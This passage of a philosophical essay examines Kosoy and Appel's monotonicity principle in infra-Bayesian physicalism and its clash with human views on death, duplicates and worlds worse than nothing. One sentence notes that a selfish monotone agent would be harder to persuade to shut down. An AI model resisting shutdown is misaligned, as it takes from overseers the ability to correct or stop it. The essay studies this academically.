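| G alone | 0.2 | G alone or both | 0.4 |
| P alone | 0.9 | P alone or both | 0.9 |
| Both G and P | 0.4 | Both | 0.4 |

The loss for an empty universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the same as for a universe containing only pain, so the agent is now indifferent between the two. The loss for G alone doubles to 0.4, so the agent also becomes indifferent between G alone and G with P. All four inequalities that monotonicity imposes now hold, two of them only as equalities.

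The envelope leaves the loss for P alone at 0.9 and raises the loss for the empty universe to the same value, because the agent dislikes P so much. As far as the agent can tell, a universe that looks empty might contain P somewhere out of sight, and the agent plans for that case. The agent's original loss function still includes its dislike of pain, but that dislike can't influence any decision about whether to create P.

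This leads to worse choices than ties would suggest. Imagine a machine that will start either G or P in an otherwise empty universe. The typical person compares 0.5, the loss if they leave the machine off, with an average of 0.2 and 0.9. They will switch it on only if the chance of G is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. The agent compares 0.9 with an average of 0.4 and 0.9, so any chance of G is enough. With a 1% chance of G and a 99% chance of P, the expected loss is

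0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.895,

which is slightly below 0.9, and the agent switches the machine on.

### A selfish agent's death and its copies

To apply the principle to a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel start from an ordinary Cartesian loss function, which gives a number to every complete life. A complete life lasts until a fixed time limit, so an agent that dies early has lived through only the beginning of one. They then turn this into a loss that depends on what the universe runs:

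1. Find all the histories that the universe actually runs the agent through.
2. For each history, find the complete life with the highest loss that begins in this way.
3. Take the lowest of these numbers.

Suppose a complete life lasts two days, each good or bad. The loss is 0 for two good days, 0.4 for a good day followed by a bad one, 0.5 for a bad day followed by a good one, and 1 for two bad days.

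| What the universe runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| One copy: good day, good day | 0 |
| One copy: good day, bad day | 0.4 |
| One copy: good day, then death | 0.4 |
| One copy: bad day, then death | 1 |
| Two copies: one has two good days, the other two bad days | 0 |
| Two copies: one has a good day and then a bad day, the other two bad days | 0.4 |

If there is only one copy of the agent and it lives to the time limit, the loss is the same as in the Cartesian model. Kosoy and Appel prove a more general version of this for a single agent in an ordinary environment where nothing simulates the agent having experiences it doesn't really have. The two models give different losses when the agent dies early or has copies.

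Death after a good day has a loss of 0.4, the same as a good day followed by a bad one. Somebody who would rather die than have the bad day needs a loss below 0.4 for that death, but the formula can't produce one because it always scores an early death by the worst life that could have followed. In a realistic example, the worst continuation would be torture until the time limit, so the agent would be indifferent between dying peacefully after forty happy years and being tortured for all the years that remained. The hospital patients who considered life on a breathing machine worse than death can't have a loss function of this kind, since the formula includes life on a breathing machine among the possible continuations. Kosoy and Appel also note that a selfish agent with such a loss would be harder to persuade to shut down.

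When there are several copies, only the best-off one affects the loss, so the extra copy in the burning building, from the earlier example, counts for nothing. The rule also makes the agent reckless. Suppose the universe is certain to contain two future copies of an agent, one that will see a coin land heads and one that will see it land tails. Before the toss, the agent can stake everything it owns on heads to win a small prize. If it bets, one copy ends up slightly richer and the other is ruined. The formula counts only the richer copy, so the agent bets. (If the coin will land only one way and only one copy will exist, the agent weighs the two results by their probabilities and can refuse.)

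The principle doesn't require this formula. Kosoy and Appel call the definition "somewhat arbitrary", unlike monotonicity itself. When a reader asked about alternatives, Kosoy replied that one could add up values over all the programs that run, and that taking the minimum had seemed less "extreme". With a sum, the ruined gambler would also count, and the agent might turn the bet down. But running a program, even the copy in the burning building, still couldn't add to the total loss.

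A similar formula works for agents that aren't selfish. Kosoy and Appel's example is an agent that wants gliders to exist. Gliders are small patterns that crawl across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules determine each cell's next state. A stretch of the game's history counts as real for this agent if the universe runs the computations that lead from each state to the next. The agent assumes the worst about the rest of the grid and then takes the best real stretch.

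They suggest that human values might fit the same pattern if a "theory of people" implicit in the brain replaced the rules of the game. The destruction of everything that matters would then play the role that death plays for a selfish agent, and extra worlds would play the role of extra copies. The theory thus implies that no world is net negative.

### Suffering in places nobody can see

The derivation so far depends on the bridge transform. Matolcsi (2023), in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, argues that infra-Bayesian agents have the monotonicity problem even without the transform. This essay contains the deal that trades a hundred years of torture for a child's ice cream.

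The argument assumes that when several perfect copies of a person undergo exactly the same torture, the total harm grows more slowly than the number of copies. Matolcsi's reason, which resembles Kosoy's point about servers, is that a computer simulating a person being tortured doesn't seem to do twice as much harm if it double-checks every step. The harm added by one more victim then depends on how many identical victims there already are.

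| How harm grows with the number of identical victims | Harm from the first victim | Harm from one more after a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number | 1 | 1 |
| As its square root | 1 | 0.0000005 |
| As a logarithm | 1 | About 0.0000000000014 |
| Only the first victim counts | 1 | 0 |

An infra-Bayesian agent expects the parts of the universe it knows nothing about to be as bad as possible. It has never seen the inside of a quark, so it assumes that quarks are full of every kind of suffering, including vast numbers of copies of the man it is about to create, all enduring the same torture. One more victim adds almost nothing to this. The agent doesn't assume that quarks also contain children eating ice cream, because that would make the universe better. The child's ice cream is therefore the first of its kind and counts in full, so the agent accepts the deal.

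The problem comes from assuming that the hidden copies are all bad ones, not from the idea of a universe with many copies in it. Many people think the universe could be infinite, in which case everything that happens here may also be happening somewhere else. Even then, as Matolcsi points out, an agent with ordinary probabilities would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream. Both would matter less at the margin, and the torture would still be far worse than the ice cream is good.

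Someone could avoid the argument's conclusion by claiming that a trillion identical tortures are a trillion times as bad as one. Kosoy and Appel would have to rebuild their theory to make that claim, because the theory doesn't count identical copies (see the last row of the table).

Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism leads to the monotonicity principle only if we also assume that the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes this assumption, but an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to. It can assign probabilities to several hypotheses and be pessimistic only about what each one leaves open. Suppose it gives a probability of one half to a hypothesis on which there are no minds inside quarks. If that hypothesis is true, the tortured man's experience hasn't already occurred elsewhere. The agent then weighs an ice cream against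 half the badness of a hundred years of torture, and it refuses the deal.

So Matolcsi's argument works against agents whose hypotheses all allow for hidden suffering. Kosoy and Appel's agent is one of these, whatever hypotheses it starts with, because it applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, and the transform always allows for more computations to be running.

Kosoy also justifies the assumption in the reply by saying that it makes hypotheses behave well under refinement. Kosoy conjectures that this matters for learning but acknowledges that nobody knows whether it is necessary. The case for requiring monotone preferences therefore depends on an unproved conjecture about what learning requires.

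### Four ways to explain the clash

Kosoy and Appel recognised from the start that people seem to have preferences their theory rules out. When a reader asked how the theory could model humans, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy began the answer with "I don't know". About a year after publication, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every known solution "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

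The original paper offers four explanations, which Kosoy and Appel put roughly in order of plausibility, starting with the one they found most plausible:

1. **People aren't perfect physicalists.** A perfect physicalist has to obey the monotonicity principle, but our ancestors had no need to be physicalists, and it took many centuries for people to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically special. To describe human values, one might need a theory of Cartesian agents living in a physical universe. It could include a "theory of epiphenomena", a rule added to the physical description that predicts, for example, which of several copies "I" will experience being.
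2. **The formalism is wrong.** There is a cheap way to avoid monotonicity, which is to build the agent's beliefs only from those cases where the universe runs no more than it has to. But beliefs would then no longer behave well under refinement, and Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way.
3. **Nobody can be certain what death is.** Every death is the agent's first, so an open-minded agent should always give some probability to an outcome that isn't really death. It will then rank death above the worst possible outcome. Someone who seems to prefer death to a terrible life may just be disinclined to believe that death is the end.
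4. **The principle is right.** People should accept its odd consequences and change their preferences to match.

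## The view that people value as if minds were not physical

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel thought it most likely that people aren't perfect physicalists. If that is right, a patient who would rather die than live on in agony is a Cartesian agent, not the kind the theory describes. The patient then isn't confused, and the theory isn't wrong about physicalist agents.

### Why people might have stayed Cartesian

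Our ancestors never met duplicates of themselves, and nobody ran simulations of them. A hunter had one body, and their experiences went wherever it went. Someone who took their own point of view for granted would have hunted just as well as someone who thought of themselves as a program run by the universe. Natural selection therefore did not favor physicalists.

The argument works well for copies and less well for death. Our ancestors did face choices between pain and death, and we would expect animals that always chose to live to leave more offspring. A reader of Kosoy and Appel's paper suggested an explanation of why people sometimes prefer death that doesn't involve dualism. On this account, some injuries and losses reduce an animal's chance of reproducing almost to zero, so evolution made the suffering they cause overwhelmingly aversive. As a side effect, the aversion can become stronger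 than the wish to live, mostly when the animal had little chance of reproducing anyway. The reader called this idea "pretty handwave-y", but it fits the hospital patients as well as the dualist explanation does.

One might expect intelligent people to have reasoned their way out of a Cartesian outlook by now. Kosoy and Appel give a reason to doubt this, at least for idealised agents that prefer simple hypotheses. A Cartesian agent judges every hypothesis by what it predicts about the agent's own observations. To state physicalism in those terms, the agent has to include its own source code, because the hypothesis is about where that code is running. Every extra bit in a hypothesis halves its initial probability, and in this framework a highly intelligent agent must have a long program. So the cleverer the agent is, the less plausible it finds physicalism to begin with, and the more data it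 needs to change its mind. (The reverse also holds: an intelligent physicalist agent starts out thinking that dualism is very unlikely.)

### A rule for which copy "I" will be

Suppose a machine duplicates someone in their sleep. One copy will wake up to the pleasant experience G and the other to the painful experience P. A complete physical description includes both copies, and a physicalist thinks there is nothing to add. But a Cartesian agent's loss depends on what it observes next, and the two copies will observe different things. So the agent needs a theory of epiphenomena, a rule for predicting which copy it will be, or how likely it is to be each one.

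An epiphenomenon is an effect that has no effects of its own, and the name fits because the rule makes no difference to physics. Two people could agree about the position of every particle but use different rules, and no outside measurement could settle their disagreement.

Kosoy and Appel don't specify a rule, but it is easy to build a simple one. Give each copy that the universe runs a weight, make the weights add up to 1, and take the weighted average of the copies' losses. With the earlier losses of 0.2 for G and 0.9 for P, and a weight of w on the copy in pain,

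L(both) = 0.2(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.2 + 0.7w.

If the weights are equal, creating the copy in pain raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.55, whereas under the best-off-copy rule it would stay at 0.2. Any positive weight on the copy in pain violates monotonicity. The typical person from the earlier example, who gave both experiences together a loss of 0.4, behaves as if they put a weight of 2/7 (about 29%) on P.

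The weights don't give an empty universe a value, because it has no copies to average over. Someone has to choose that value separately, and the choice determines whether any world is net negative.

| Outcome | Best-off copy | Average, with nothing set at 0.5 | Average, with nothing set at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| G alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
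| Both G and P | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the middle column, both P alone and G and P together are worse than nothing. In the last column, no world is worse than nothing, but adding P to G still makes the world worse. So a theory of epiphenomena can explain why somebody would object to an extra copy in the burning building, but not why they would rather there were no copies at all, unless that preference is added as an assumption.

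The rule also has to cover copies that die. Suppose the copy in pain dies at once. If its weight passes to the survivor, the loss falls from 0.55 to 0.2, and a selfish person facing duplication should hope that somebody kills any suffering copy. If the dead copy keeps its weight, the result depends on the loss assigned to a painful life that ends early, which a Cartesian agent can set to any value. Physics doesn't favour either version.

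Averaging can also count the addition of another miserable person as an improvement. If the only copy is in P, with a loss of 0.9, adding a second copy with a loss of 0.8 lowers the average loss to 0.85. This makes sense for someone wondering where they will wake up, since they now have a chance of waking up somewhere slightly less awful, but much less sense as a judgement about which world is better.

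### Whether the copies should have equal weight

Equal weights seem natural, and Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004) gives a well-known argument for something close to them. Dr. Evil is in a fortress on the Moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message saying that people on Earth have made an exact duplicate of him in an exact replica of the fortress. The duplicate has just received the same message, and the people on Earth will torture him unless the duplicate surrenders. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to anybody else, but nothing he can see or remember tells him that he isn't the duplicate. Elga's indifference principle requires him to be equally confident of being each person in the world whose situation feels exactly like his. That means a 50% chance of torture if he carries on, so he should surrender.

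Elga supports the principle with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate both wake up, and neither can tell which he is. Let a be the probability Al should give to being the original. Whether he is the original does not depend on the coin, so "heads, and I am the original" has probability 0.1a, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has probability 0.9(1 − a).

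Now suppose that only one of them wakes up, the original if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes up should still think heads is 10% likely, because someone was going to wake up feeling exactly like this either way. Heads with the original must then be one ninth as likely as tails with the duplicate:

0.1a / 0.9(1 − a) = 1/9, so a = 1/2.

Brian Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil with Indifference?* (2005), objects that principles like this one confuse uncertainty with risk. Someone who has no idea which copy they are may have no definite probability to work with, unlike someone betting on a fair coin. In that case, an agent that considers every possible weighting and plans for the worst will put all of the weight on the copy in pain, and the loss for G and P together is 0.9. This is the reverse of the best-off-copy rule, because only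 the worst-off copy counts.

Even if Elga is right, his principle covers only some of the cases where the weights are needed. It applies to people who have already been duplicated and can't tell which copy they are. Once the copies open their eyes, the one in the pleasant room can see where they are, and the principle no longer gives them any reason to worry about the other. Before the machine starts, there is only one person, who knows who and where they are. They want to know which copy they will become, but the principle concerns only where someone is now.

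Kosoy has argued that rational people would care about both copies anyway. In an exchange with Wei Dai about unsolved problems in decision theory, Kosoy compared selfishness between copies to impatience of the kind that makes people plan to save next month and then spend the money when next month comes. In both cases, different instances of the same person disagree about what to do. Someone about to be duplicated would do well to commit both copies to looking after each other, so a person who later ignores the other copy has failed to be rational. If this is right, a selfish person can have a reason to worry about the copy in pain without any extra fact about which copy they will be. (It doesn't follow that they should prefer the copy not to exist. Two monotone copies could agree to help each other and both be glad that there were two of them.)

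### Robots that learn from being copied

A person who was often duplicated might hope to learn the weights from experience. Kosoy told Dai that a Cartesian agent could find the correct rule by observing which copy it turns out to be. Kosoy's note on "anthropic reinforcement learning" shows how complicated this gets. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards, and "anthropic" refers to how an observer's evidence depends on which observers exist. The note describes a population of robots that learn in this way while their environment copies them.

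In one example, a robot in state 0 always moves to state 1, and a robot in state 1 splits into two robots, one in each state. The population starts with a single robot in state 0. The last column of the table gives the share of robots that remember going to state 1 at the first split.

| Step | Number of robots | Share who remember state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3/5 |
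| 5 | 8 | 5/8 |

The split is even, and nothing about the past changes after step 2. But the robots in state 1 multiply sooner, so the proportion of robots with each memory keeps shifting. At step 2, 1/2 of the robots remember going to state 1, and at step 3, 2/3 do, so no single probability of having gone there matches the population at both steps.

In this example, the share eventually settles at about 62%. Kosoy gives another example in which the answer depends on what the robots do. One action sends each robot to either state with equal probability. If the robots always then duplicate everyone in state 0, two thirds of the resulting population will remember landing in state 0. If they always duplicate everyone in state 1 instead, only one third will. The apparent odds of landing in state 0 therefore depend on a later decision. No single ordinary probability distribution can describe this,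 but Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian agent can still learn to act well here because its hypotheses can allow for an environment that seems to anticipate its choices.

Kosoy expects the result to hold for any fixed way of weighting the robots. Whether every robot counts equally or some count more, the average robot under those weights should still learn to do well. Kosoy describes these weightings as different frames of reference. This generality is convenient for a theory of learning, but it means that the need to learn doesn't determine which weights to use.

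A person's own history doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose every copy of a person goes through the G and P machine ten times. There are then 1,024 copies, one of whom remembers waking up in pain all ten times and may well conclude that the rule favours pain. About two thirds of the copies remember between four and six painful awakenings, which suggests equal weights. But treating those copies as typical and the unlucky one as a fluke already assumes that every copy counts equally. Someone who believed in a rule that favours pain would consider the unlucky copy's history representative.

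### Transcartesian agents

In a comment on Matolcsi's essay, Kosoy mentioned "transcartesian agents" as another way to explain or avoid the monotonicity principle. Kosoy had developed the idea while trying to design an AI that works out what its user values and then pursues it. If the user has Cartesian preferences, an AI that assumes everyone is a physicalist will get those preferences wrong. A transcartesian agent therefore gives the user, but not itself, a special place in the universe.

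A transcartesian hypothesis combines the usual beliefs about physics and mathematics with a map from each physical state to a history, which is supposedly what the user has done and observed. The actions in that history must be the ones that the user's own program would choose, given the observations. Without this condition, the map could pick out a stranger's history. The loss can then depend on the user's history in any way, with no requirement of monotonicity. It can therefore represent the preferences of a user who would rather die after forty good years than spend the next ten in agony.

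The map is a precise version of a theory of epiphenomena. If a physical state contains two copies of the user, one in G and one in P, the map identifies one of their histories as the user's own. An agent that thought two such maps equally likely would have an expected loss of 0.55, as in the simple model.

The drawback is that bridge rules come back, this time for the user. A transcartesian agent can therefore end up with some of the odd beliefs that Cartesian agents are prone to, such as that the user is living in a simulation. Somebody in another universe could simulate the user and put the user's observations in a place that is very easy to describe. A Cartesian agent that prefers simple hypotheses may find this more plausible than the real world, where describing the location of one human brain takes a lot of information. Kosoy doesn't consider this a failure of the AI, since the user,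 as a Cartesian agent, would find the same hypothesis compelling.

This view is still uncomfortable to apply to people. Kosoy told Dai that Cartesian agents probably always come to believe in some kind of simulation. If they do, whoever runs the simulation decides which copy the agents will experience being, and the agents may end up bargaining with the simulators and behaving much like physicalists. Kosoy declined to speculate about what that would look like in humans.

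### How people reason about duplicates

In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), the psychologists Bruce Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Paul Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children learned about hidden physical features of the original, such as a marble in its stomach, and gave it something to remember, for example by showing it a drawing. They were more likely to say that the second hamster had the physical features than the memories. They were also more willing to believe that the machine could copy pictures stored in a digital camera than that it could copy the memories, so they weren't just assuming that it couldn't copy stored information.

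Matthias Forstmann and Pascal Burgmer found something similar in adults. In *Adults Are Intuitive Mind-Body Dualists* (2015), participants imagined a perfect physical duplicate of a person and judged which of the person's properties it would have. They thought it would have fewer of the mental properties than of the physical ones, and the gap was larger when they had less chance to reflect. Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that people are dualists by default and can partly correct this by thinking.

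These results fit Kosoy and Appel's guess that people don't naturally think of a mind as something the physical facts determine. But someone who says that the second hamster doesn't remember the drawing may only mean that it can't remember something it never saw, however similar its brain is to the first hamster's. Many physicalist philosophers would agree, because they think that a real memory has to be caused by the event in the right way. Having a marble in the stomach doesn't depend on how it got there.

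Michael Barlev and Andrew Shtulman dispute the general claim that people are natural dualists. In *Minds, bodies, spirits, and gods* (2021), they argue that people intuitively think of minds as embodied and have to learn to imagine spirits without bodies. Sara Weaver and John Turri's *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018) provides evidence against the more specific idea that people expect to be exactly one of their copies. Participants read stories in which one person seems to end up in two places, and they consistently judged that the same person was in both. Someone who thinks this way doesn't need a rule about which copy they will be.

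Dualism about minds is also not quite enough for the explanation, because a dualist could have monotone preferences. Someone could believe in immaterial souls and still think that every additional soul is a blessing, even one in torment. None of these experiments asked the question that bears on monotonicity, which is whether it would be better for a suffering duplicate not to exist.

### Worlds with no copy of oneself in them

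People's preferences still violate monotonicity when their own point of view is not involved. Most of Caviola and colleagues' participants objected to adding a miserable person to an empty world, which contained no copy of themselves, so no theory about which copy "I" will be bears on their judgement. If a Cartesian outlook caused the violations, they should fade in such cases.

Committed physicalists make the same judgement. Kosoy and Appel say they can imagine worlds they would call net negative. Matolcsi takes for granted that a perfect computer simulation of someone being tortured is bad, which a dualist would be unlikely to assume. A defender of the Cartesian explanation can reply that people's values may lag behind their beliefs, so that a convinced physicalist still has a dualist's preferences. That is possible, but the simplest Cartesian preferences would make people indifferent to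 a disconnected world rather than opposed to it.

One could explain a Cartesian agent's objection to the world of torture by saying that the agent dislikes believing that world exists, since the belief is part of its own experience. But such an agent would be just as happy to forget about that world as to prevent it. Someone who would rather prevent the torture and still believe it was happening than let it happen and forget about it cares about the victims, and not only about his or her own state of mind.

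Transcartesian agents don't solve this either. Kosoy allows a mixed loss function, which depends on both the user's history and which computations the universe runs. The first part can take any form, but the second still has to be monotone. If a disconnected world of torture leaves the user's history unchanged, the mixed loss can't rank that world as worse than nothing.

The remaining possibility is to extend the weights to everybody. One would imagine having some chance of being each person who exists, average their losses, and choose a separate number for a universe with no one in it. This represents the judgement that a world of pure suffering is worse than nothing. But the chance of being someone else now expresses how much that person matters, and a physicalist could use the same weights without believing in any fact about who "I" am. The liberal bridge transform, not physicalism itself,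 prevents Kosoy and Appel's agent from using them. So the Cartesian explanation may account for a selfish person's fear of waking up as the copy in the burning building, and it allows for their preference for death over agony, but it doesn't explain the objection to other people's hells.

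## The view that such preferences reflect doubt about what death is

Someone can want to die without wanting to stop existing. If they think death might lead somewhere better, they may prefer it to a miserable life even though they regard annihilation as the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel's third explanation is that people who seem to rank some lives below death are in this position. Their values are monotone, but their beliefs about death are unusual. Experience can't rule these beliefs out, because the agent has never died before.

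### How likely an afterlife has to be

Suppose annihilation has a loss of 1 and a very bad life has a loss of 0.9, which monotonicity allows. With probability p, death leads to something with a loss of only 0.2. The expected loss from dying is then

0.2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p,

which is below 0.9 once p exceeds 0.125. An agent that sees more than one chance in eight of a good afterlife will prefer death to the bad life.

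The threshold depends heavily on how the bad life compares with annihilation.

| Loss of the bad life | Chance of a good afterlife needed to prefer death |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than 62.5% |
| 0.9 | More than 12.5% |
| 0.99 | More than 1.25% |
| 1 | Any chance at all |

The last row matters because a monotone agent may rate the worst lives exactly as bad as annihilation. The slightest doubt that death is annihilation is then enough to make the agent prefer death to such a life.

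A bad afterlife can't deter a monotone agent in the same way. Even endless torment adds experiences to a life that would otherwise have stopped, so the agent must rank it at least as high as annihilation. Anyone who prefers oblivion to hell therefore violates monotonicity, however likely they think hell is.

A physicalist agent will struggle to give an afterlife a one-in-eight chance. The bridge transform leaves open that the universe runs an afterlife somewhere, but an agent that plans for the worst case ignores this possibility because it would improve the outcome. The agent can count on an afterlife only under hypotheses that definitely include one, weighted by their probability. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability, including an afterlife must add fewer than three bits for the chance to reach one in eight.

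A Cartesian agent might expect to survive death, because "when my observations stop, new ones begin" is a short rule about the agent's own observations. To a physicalist agent, though, a brain is like the camera under the towel, a complicated object with no special place in physics. A law that restarted a person's program after their brain had stopped would be extremely contrived, so a physicalist would need some other reason to expect survival, such as evidence of being in a simulation. The explanation therefore works best for people who have a Cartesian's beliefs but a physicalist's values, since their preferences wouldn't need explaining if they had a Cartesian's values too.

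### An afterlife that comes either way

The calculation also treats the bad life and the afterlife as alternatives, but a patient who lives ten more years will die at the end of them, with the same chance of an afterlife. Let c be the loss from ten bad years followed by the afterlife.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Die now | 0.2p + (1 − p) |
| Live ten bad years, then die | cp + 0.9(1 − p) |

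Dying now is better only if (c − 0.2)p is greater than 0.1(1 − p). If ten years hardly matter beside an eternity, c is also about 0.2, and dying now can at best tie with living on, even if an afterlife is certain. If c is 0.3, dying now is better only if p is above one half. The threshold is the original 12.5% only if c is 0.9, which means that an afterlife is worth nothing to someone who has first lived through the ten bad years.

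So doubt about death isn't enough to explain these preferences. The person must also think that they would lose a good part of what comes next by waiting. This could happen in Kosoy and Appel's model, where every complete life runs to a fixed time limit and each extra year of illness could use up a year of the afterlife. This condition fits poorly with the usual religious idea of eternal life. It also makes the explanation hard to apply to the time trade-off surveys, in which both of the lives on offer end in death.

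### Augustine and Aquinas on wishing not to exist

A much older argument also tries to show that people who want to die don't want to stop existing. In book III of *On Free Choice of the Will*, written around the end of the fourth century, Augustine imagines someone who would rather not exist than be unhappy. Augustine accuses this person of lying, because they are unhappy now and still don't want to die. The person reasonably answers that they may only be afraid of being unhappier after death. Augustine replies that nobody will be unhappy after death unless they deserve it.

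Augustine also has an argument that doesn't depend on what the opponent is afraid of. To choose is to choose something, and non-existence is nothing. Someone who chooses rightly ends up better off, but a person who doesn't exist can't be better off. (The second step resembles Broome's argument about people who might never have been created.)

For people who really do want to die, Augustine separates opinion from feeling. A sick man may believe that cold water will kill him and still enjoy drinking it, and sometimes the enjoyment is right and the belief is wrong. Similarly, a person in despair may believe that death is the end but feel a natural desire for peace. Augustine holds that someone at peace exists, and exists more fully than a troubled person does, so the person in despair wants rest and has mistaken it for nonexistence.

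Both arguments keep non-existence at the bottom of the ranking by reinterpreting what the person wants. Kosoy and Appel's argument requires the person to give an afterlife some real probability, so it has trouble explaining a convinced unbeliever who wants to die. Augustine's argument can explain this case, because he allows that the person may sincerely expect nothing after death and argues that they want something other than non-existence.

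Aquinas answers Augustine by name in *Whether the damned by right and deliberate reason would wish not to be*, an article in the supplement to his *Summa Theologiae*. The damned are a useful case because they have no doubts about death. They have already died and know what came next, and the alternative is, by stipulation, not existing. Aquinas agrees that non-existence can't be desirable in itself, but he argues that it can be desirable as relief from misery, since "to lack an evil is a kind of good", a principle he takes from Aristotle. The damned can therefore prefer, by deliberate reason, not to exist.

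In the main text of *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas is closer to Augustine, but adds that people want an evil removed only because it deprives them of some kind of being, so even the wish not to exist depends on a wish for being. But monotonicity concerns only how an agent ranks outcomes, not why. If the damned rank annihilation above continuing as they are, their preferences aren't monotone, even if they want annihilation purely for the relief.

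Patients' own accounts seem closer to Aquinas's view. *A bioethical perspective on the meanings behind a wish to hasten death* reviews studies of people with such a wish and finds that it could mean preferring an early death to prolonged suffering, escaping an unbearable situation or keeping control over dying. Augustine could still interpret the wish to escape as a wish for peace.

### What believers and unbelievers choose

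If people rank some states of health below death because they doubt that death is annihilation, firm believers in an afterlife should do so most, and people who are sure that death is the end shouldn't do so at all. The best direct evidence suggests the opposite. In *(Belief in) life after death impacts the utility of life before it*, Jakubczyk, Golicki and Niewada (2016) analysed time trade-off answers from 321 people in Poland, about a third of whom definitely believed in life after death. These strong believers had about a third lower odds of ranking a state below death (an odds ratio of 0.67). They were also more likely to refuse to give up any time.

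Other surveys found little or no effect. In the Dutch sample of 1,067 people used in *Back to the future* (2016), by van Nooten, van Exel and colleagues, 56% believed in heaven, reincarnation or some other life after death. Believers gave up about 0.2 fewer years out of ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey had no separate task for states worse than death. For *Is bad living better than good death* (2015), Jin, Liu and colleagues asked 1,296 people in China about the afterlife and about the saying in the title, which comes close to stating monotonicity for one's own life. People who agreed that bad living is better were more likely to give health states positive values. The study's summary does not list belief in an afterlife as an influence.

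Decisions about real treatment show a similar pattern, although the studies below measured religion in general, not belief in an afterlife. Among the dialysis patients in *Association Between Self-reported Importance of Religious or Spiritual Beliefs and End-of-Life Care*, about 43% of those who called religious or spiritual beliefs definitely important wanted mechanical ventilation if they needed it, compared with 28% of those who called them definitely unimportant. *Investigating the relationship between euthanasia and/or assisted suicide* describes Swiss records in which assisted deaths were more common among people with no religious affiliation.

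None of this refutes the explanation, because believers often also think they have a duty not to shorten their lives. Jakubczyk and colleagues suspect that the effect in Poland comes from the time trade-off, which asks people to give up years of life, and that believers and unbelievers may not differ in how they value illness. An Irish survey of 160 people, nearly all Catholic, supports the idea that duty matters. The survey, reported in *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states* (Barry, Hobbins and colleagues, 2018), found that weekly churchgoers were less likely to support euthanasia, and that people who supported it were more likely to rate states as worse than death.

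A believer may even think that a good afterlife depends on not choosing death. In that case, a monotone agent with a strong belief in heaven would hold on to life, as the Polish believers did. But this doesn't explain why unbelievers also rank some states below death, unless they secretly doubt that death is annihilation. *Travelling to die*, a study of Israelis considering assisted death in Switzerland, includes a man who does not believe in an afterlife. He might still give it a small probability, and if he thinks the life ahead of him is almost as bad as annihilation, that would be enough for him to prefer death.

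### Telling a belief from a value

One can always reply that people with these preferences secretly doubt that death is the end, because the same choices can fit different beliefs. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* acknowledges this when it proposes that the preferences "can be reinterpreted as a prior" that leans towards not believing in death.

| Person | Loss of annihilation | Chance of an afterlife | Loss of the afterlife | Expected loss from dying |
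|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0 | – | 0.8 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Ana is certain that death is the end and ranks the bad life below it, so her preferences aren't monotone. Ben and Cal have monotone preferences but different beliefs about death. All three prefer death to the bad life and make the same choice in any gamble between death and other lives, because each treats death as a loss of 0.8. Offering them bets on the afterlife wouldn't reveal their beliefs, because they couldn't collect any winnings after they died.

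The difference shows up when beliefs change. If Ben loses his faith and his chance of an afterlife falls to 0.05, his expected loss from dying rises to 0.96 and he now prefers the bad life. Ana has no faith to lose, so her preference cannot change in this way. One could follow people whose beliefs about the afterlife change and see whether their views about which lives are worse than death change too, but losing a religion also tends to change a person's sense of duty.

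It also matters when somebody else has to decide. A guardian who is sure that death is the end, and who wants to act on the patient's values, would choose death for Ana and continued life for Ben, although both would have chosen death. An AI that learned its user's loss function but kept its own beliefs, as in one of the arrangements Kosoy and Appel discuss, would face the same problem. Treating Ana like Ben would overrule her decision about her own life because of a belief she never had.

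A better test uses a choice that doesn't involve death. Suppose a patient can have an operation under general anaesthetic, or can stay awake in agony and then take a drug that erases all memory of it. Recovery is the same either way, so the second option contains everything in the first plus the agony. A monotone patient can't prefer the anaesthetic. Most people surely would, and doubt about what death is can't explain their preference, because patients routinely wake up from anaesthetics.

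### Worlds in which nobody dies

Kosoy and Appel say in a single sentence that similar reasoning applies to agents that aren't selfish. Presumably the destruction of everything that matters again takes the place of death. Nobody has seen that happen either, so an open-minded agent should give some probability to something of value surviving it. Someone who says extinction would be better than permanent, brutal tyranny may be imagining that a kinder species would evolve afterwards. If the tyranny would prevent this, even a monotone agent could prefer extinction.

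The explanation fails when the uncertainty is the same for both worlds being compared. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants imagined adding one miserable person to an empty universe. Suppose a participant assigns probability q to the empty universe containing a hidden pleasant experience, G. The miserable person's experience is P, as before, and adding it doesn't affect G.

| World | Expected loss |
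|---|---|
| Without the miserable person | (1 − q) × L(nothing) + q × L(G) |
| With the miserable person | (1 − q) × L(P) + q × L(both) |

Monotonicity requires L(nothing) to be at least L(P), and L(G) to be at least L(both). The first line is therefore at least as high as the second for every q, so a monotone agent can't object to the addition. Doubt can make a monotone agent object only if the agent thinks adding the miserable person would prevent something good.

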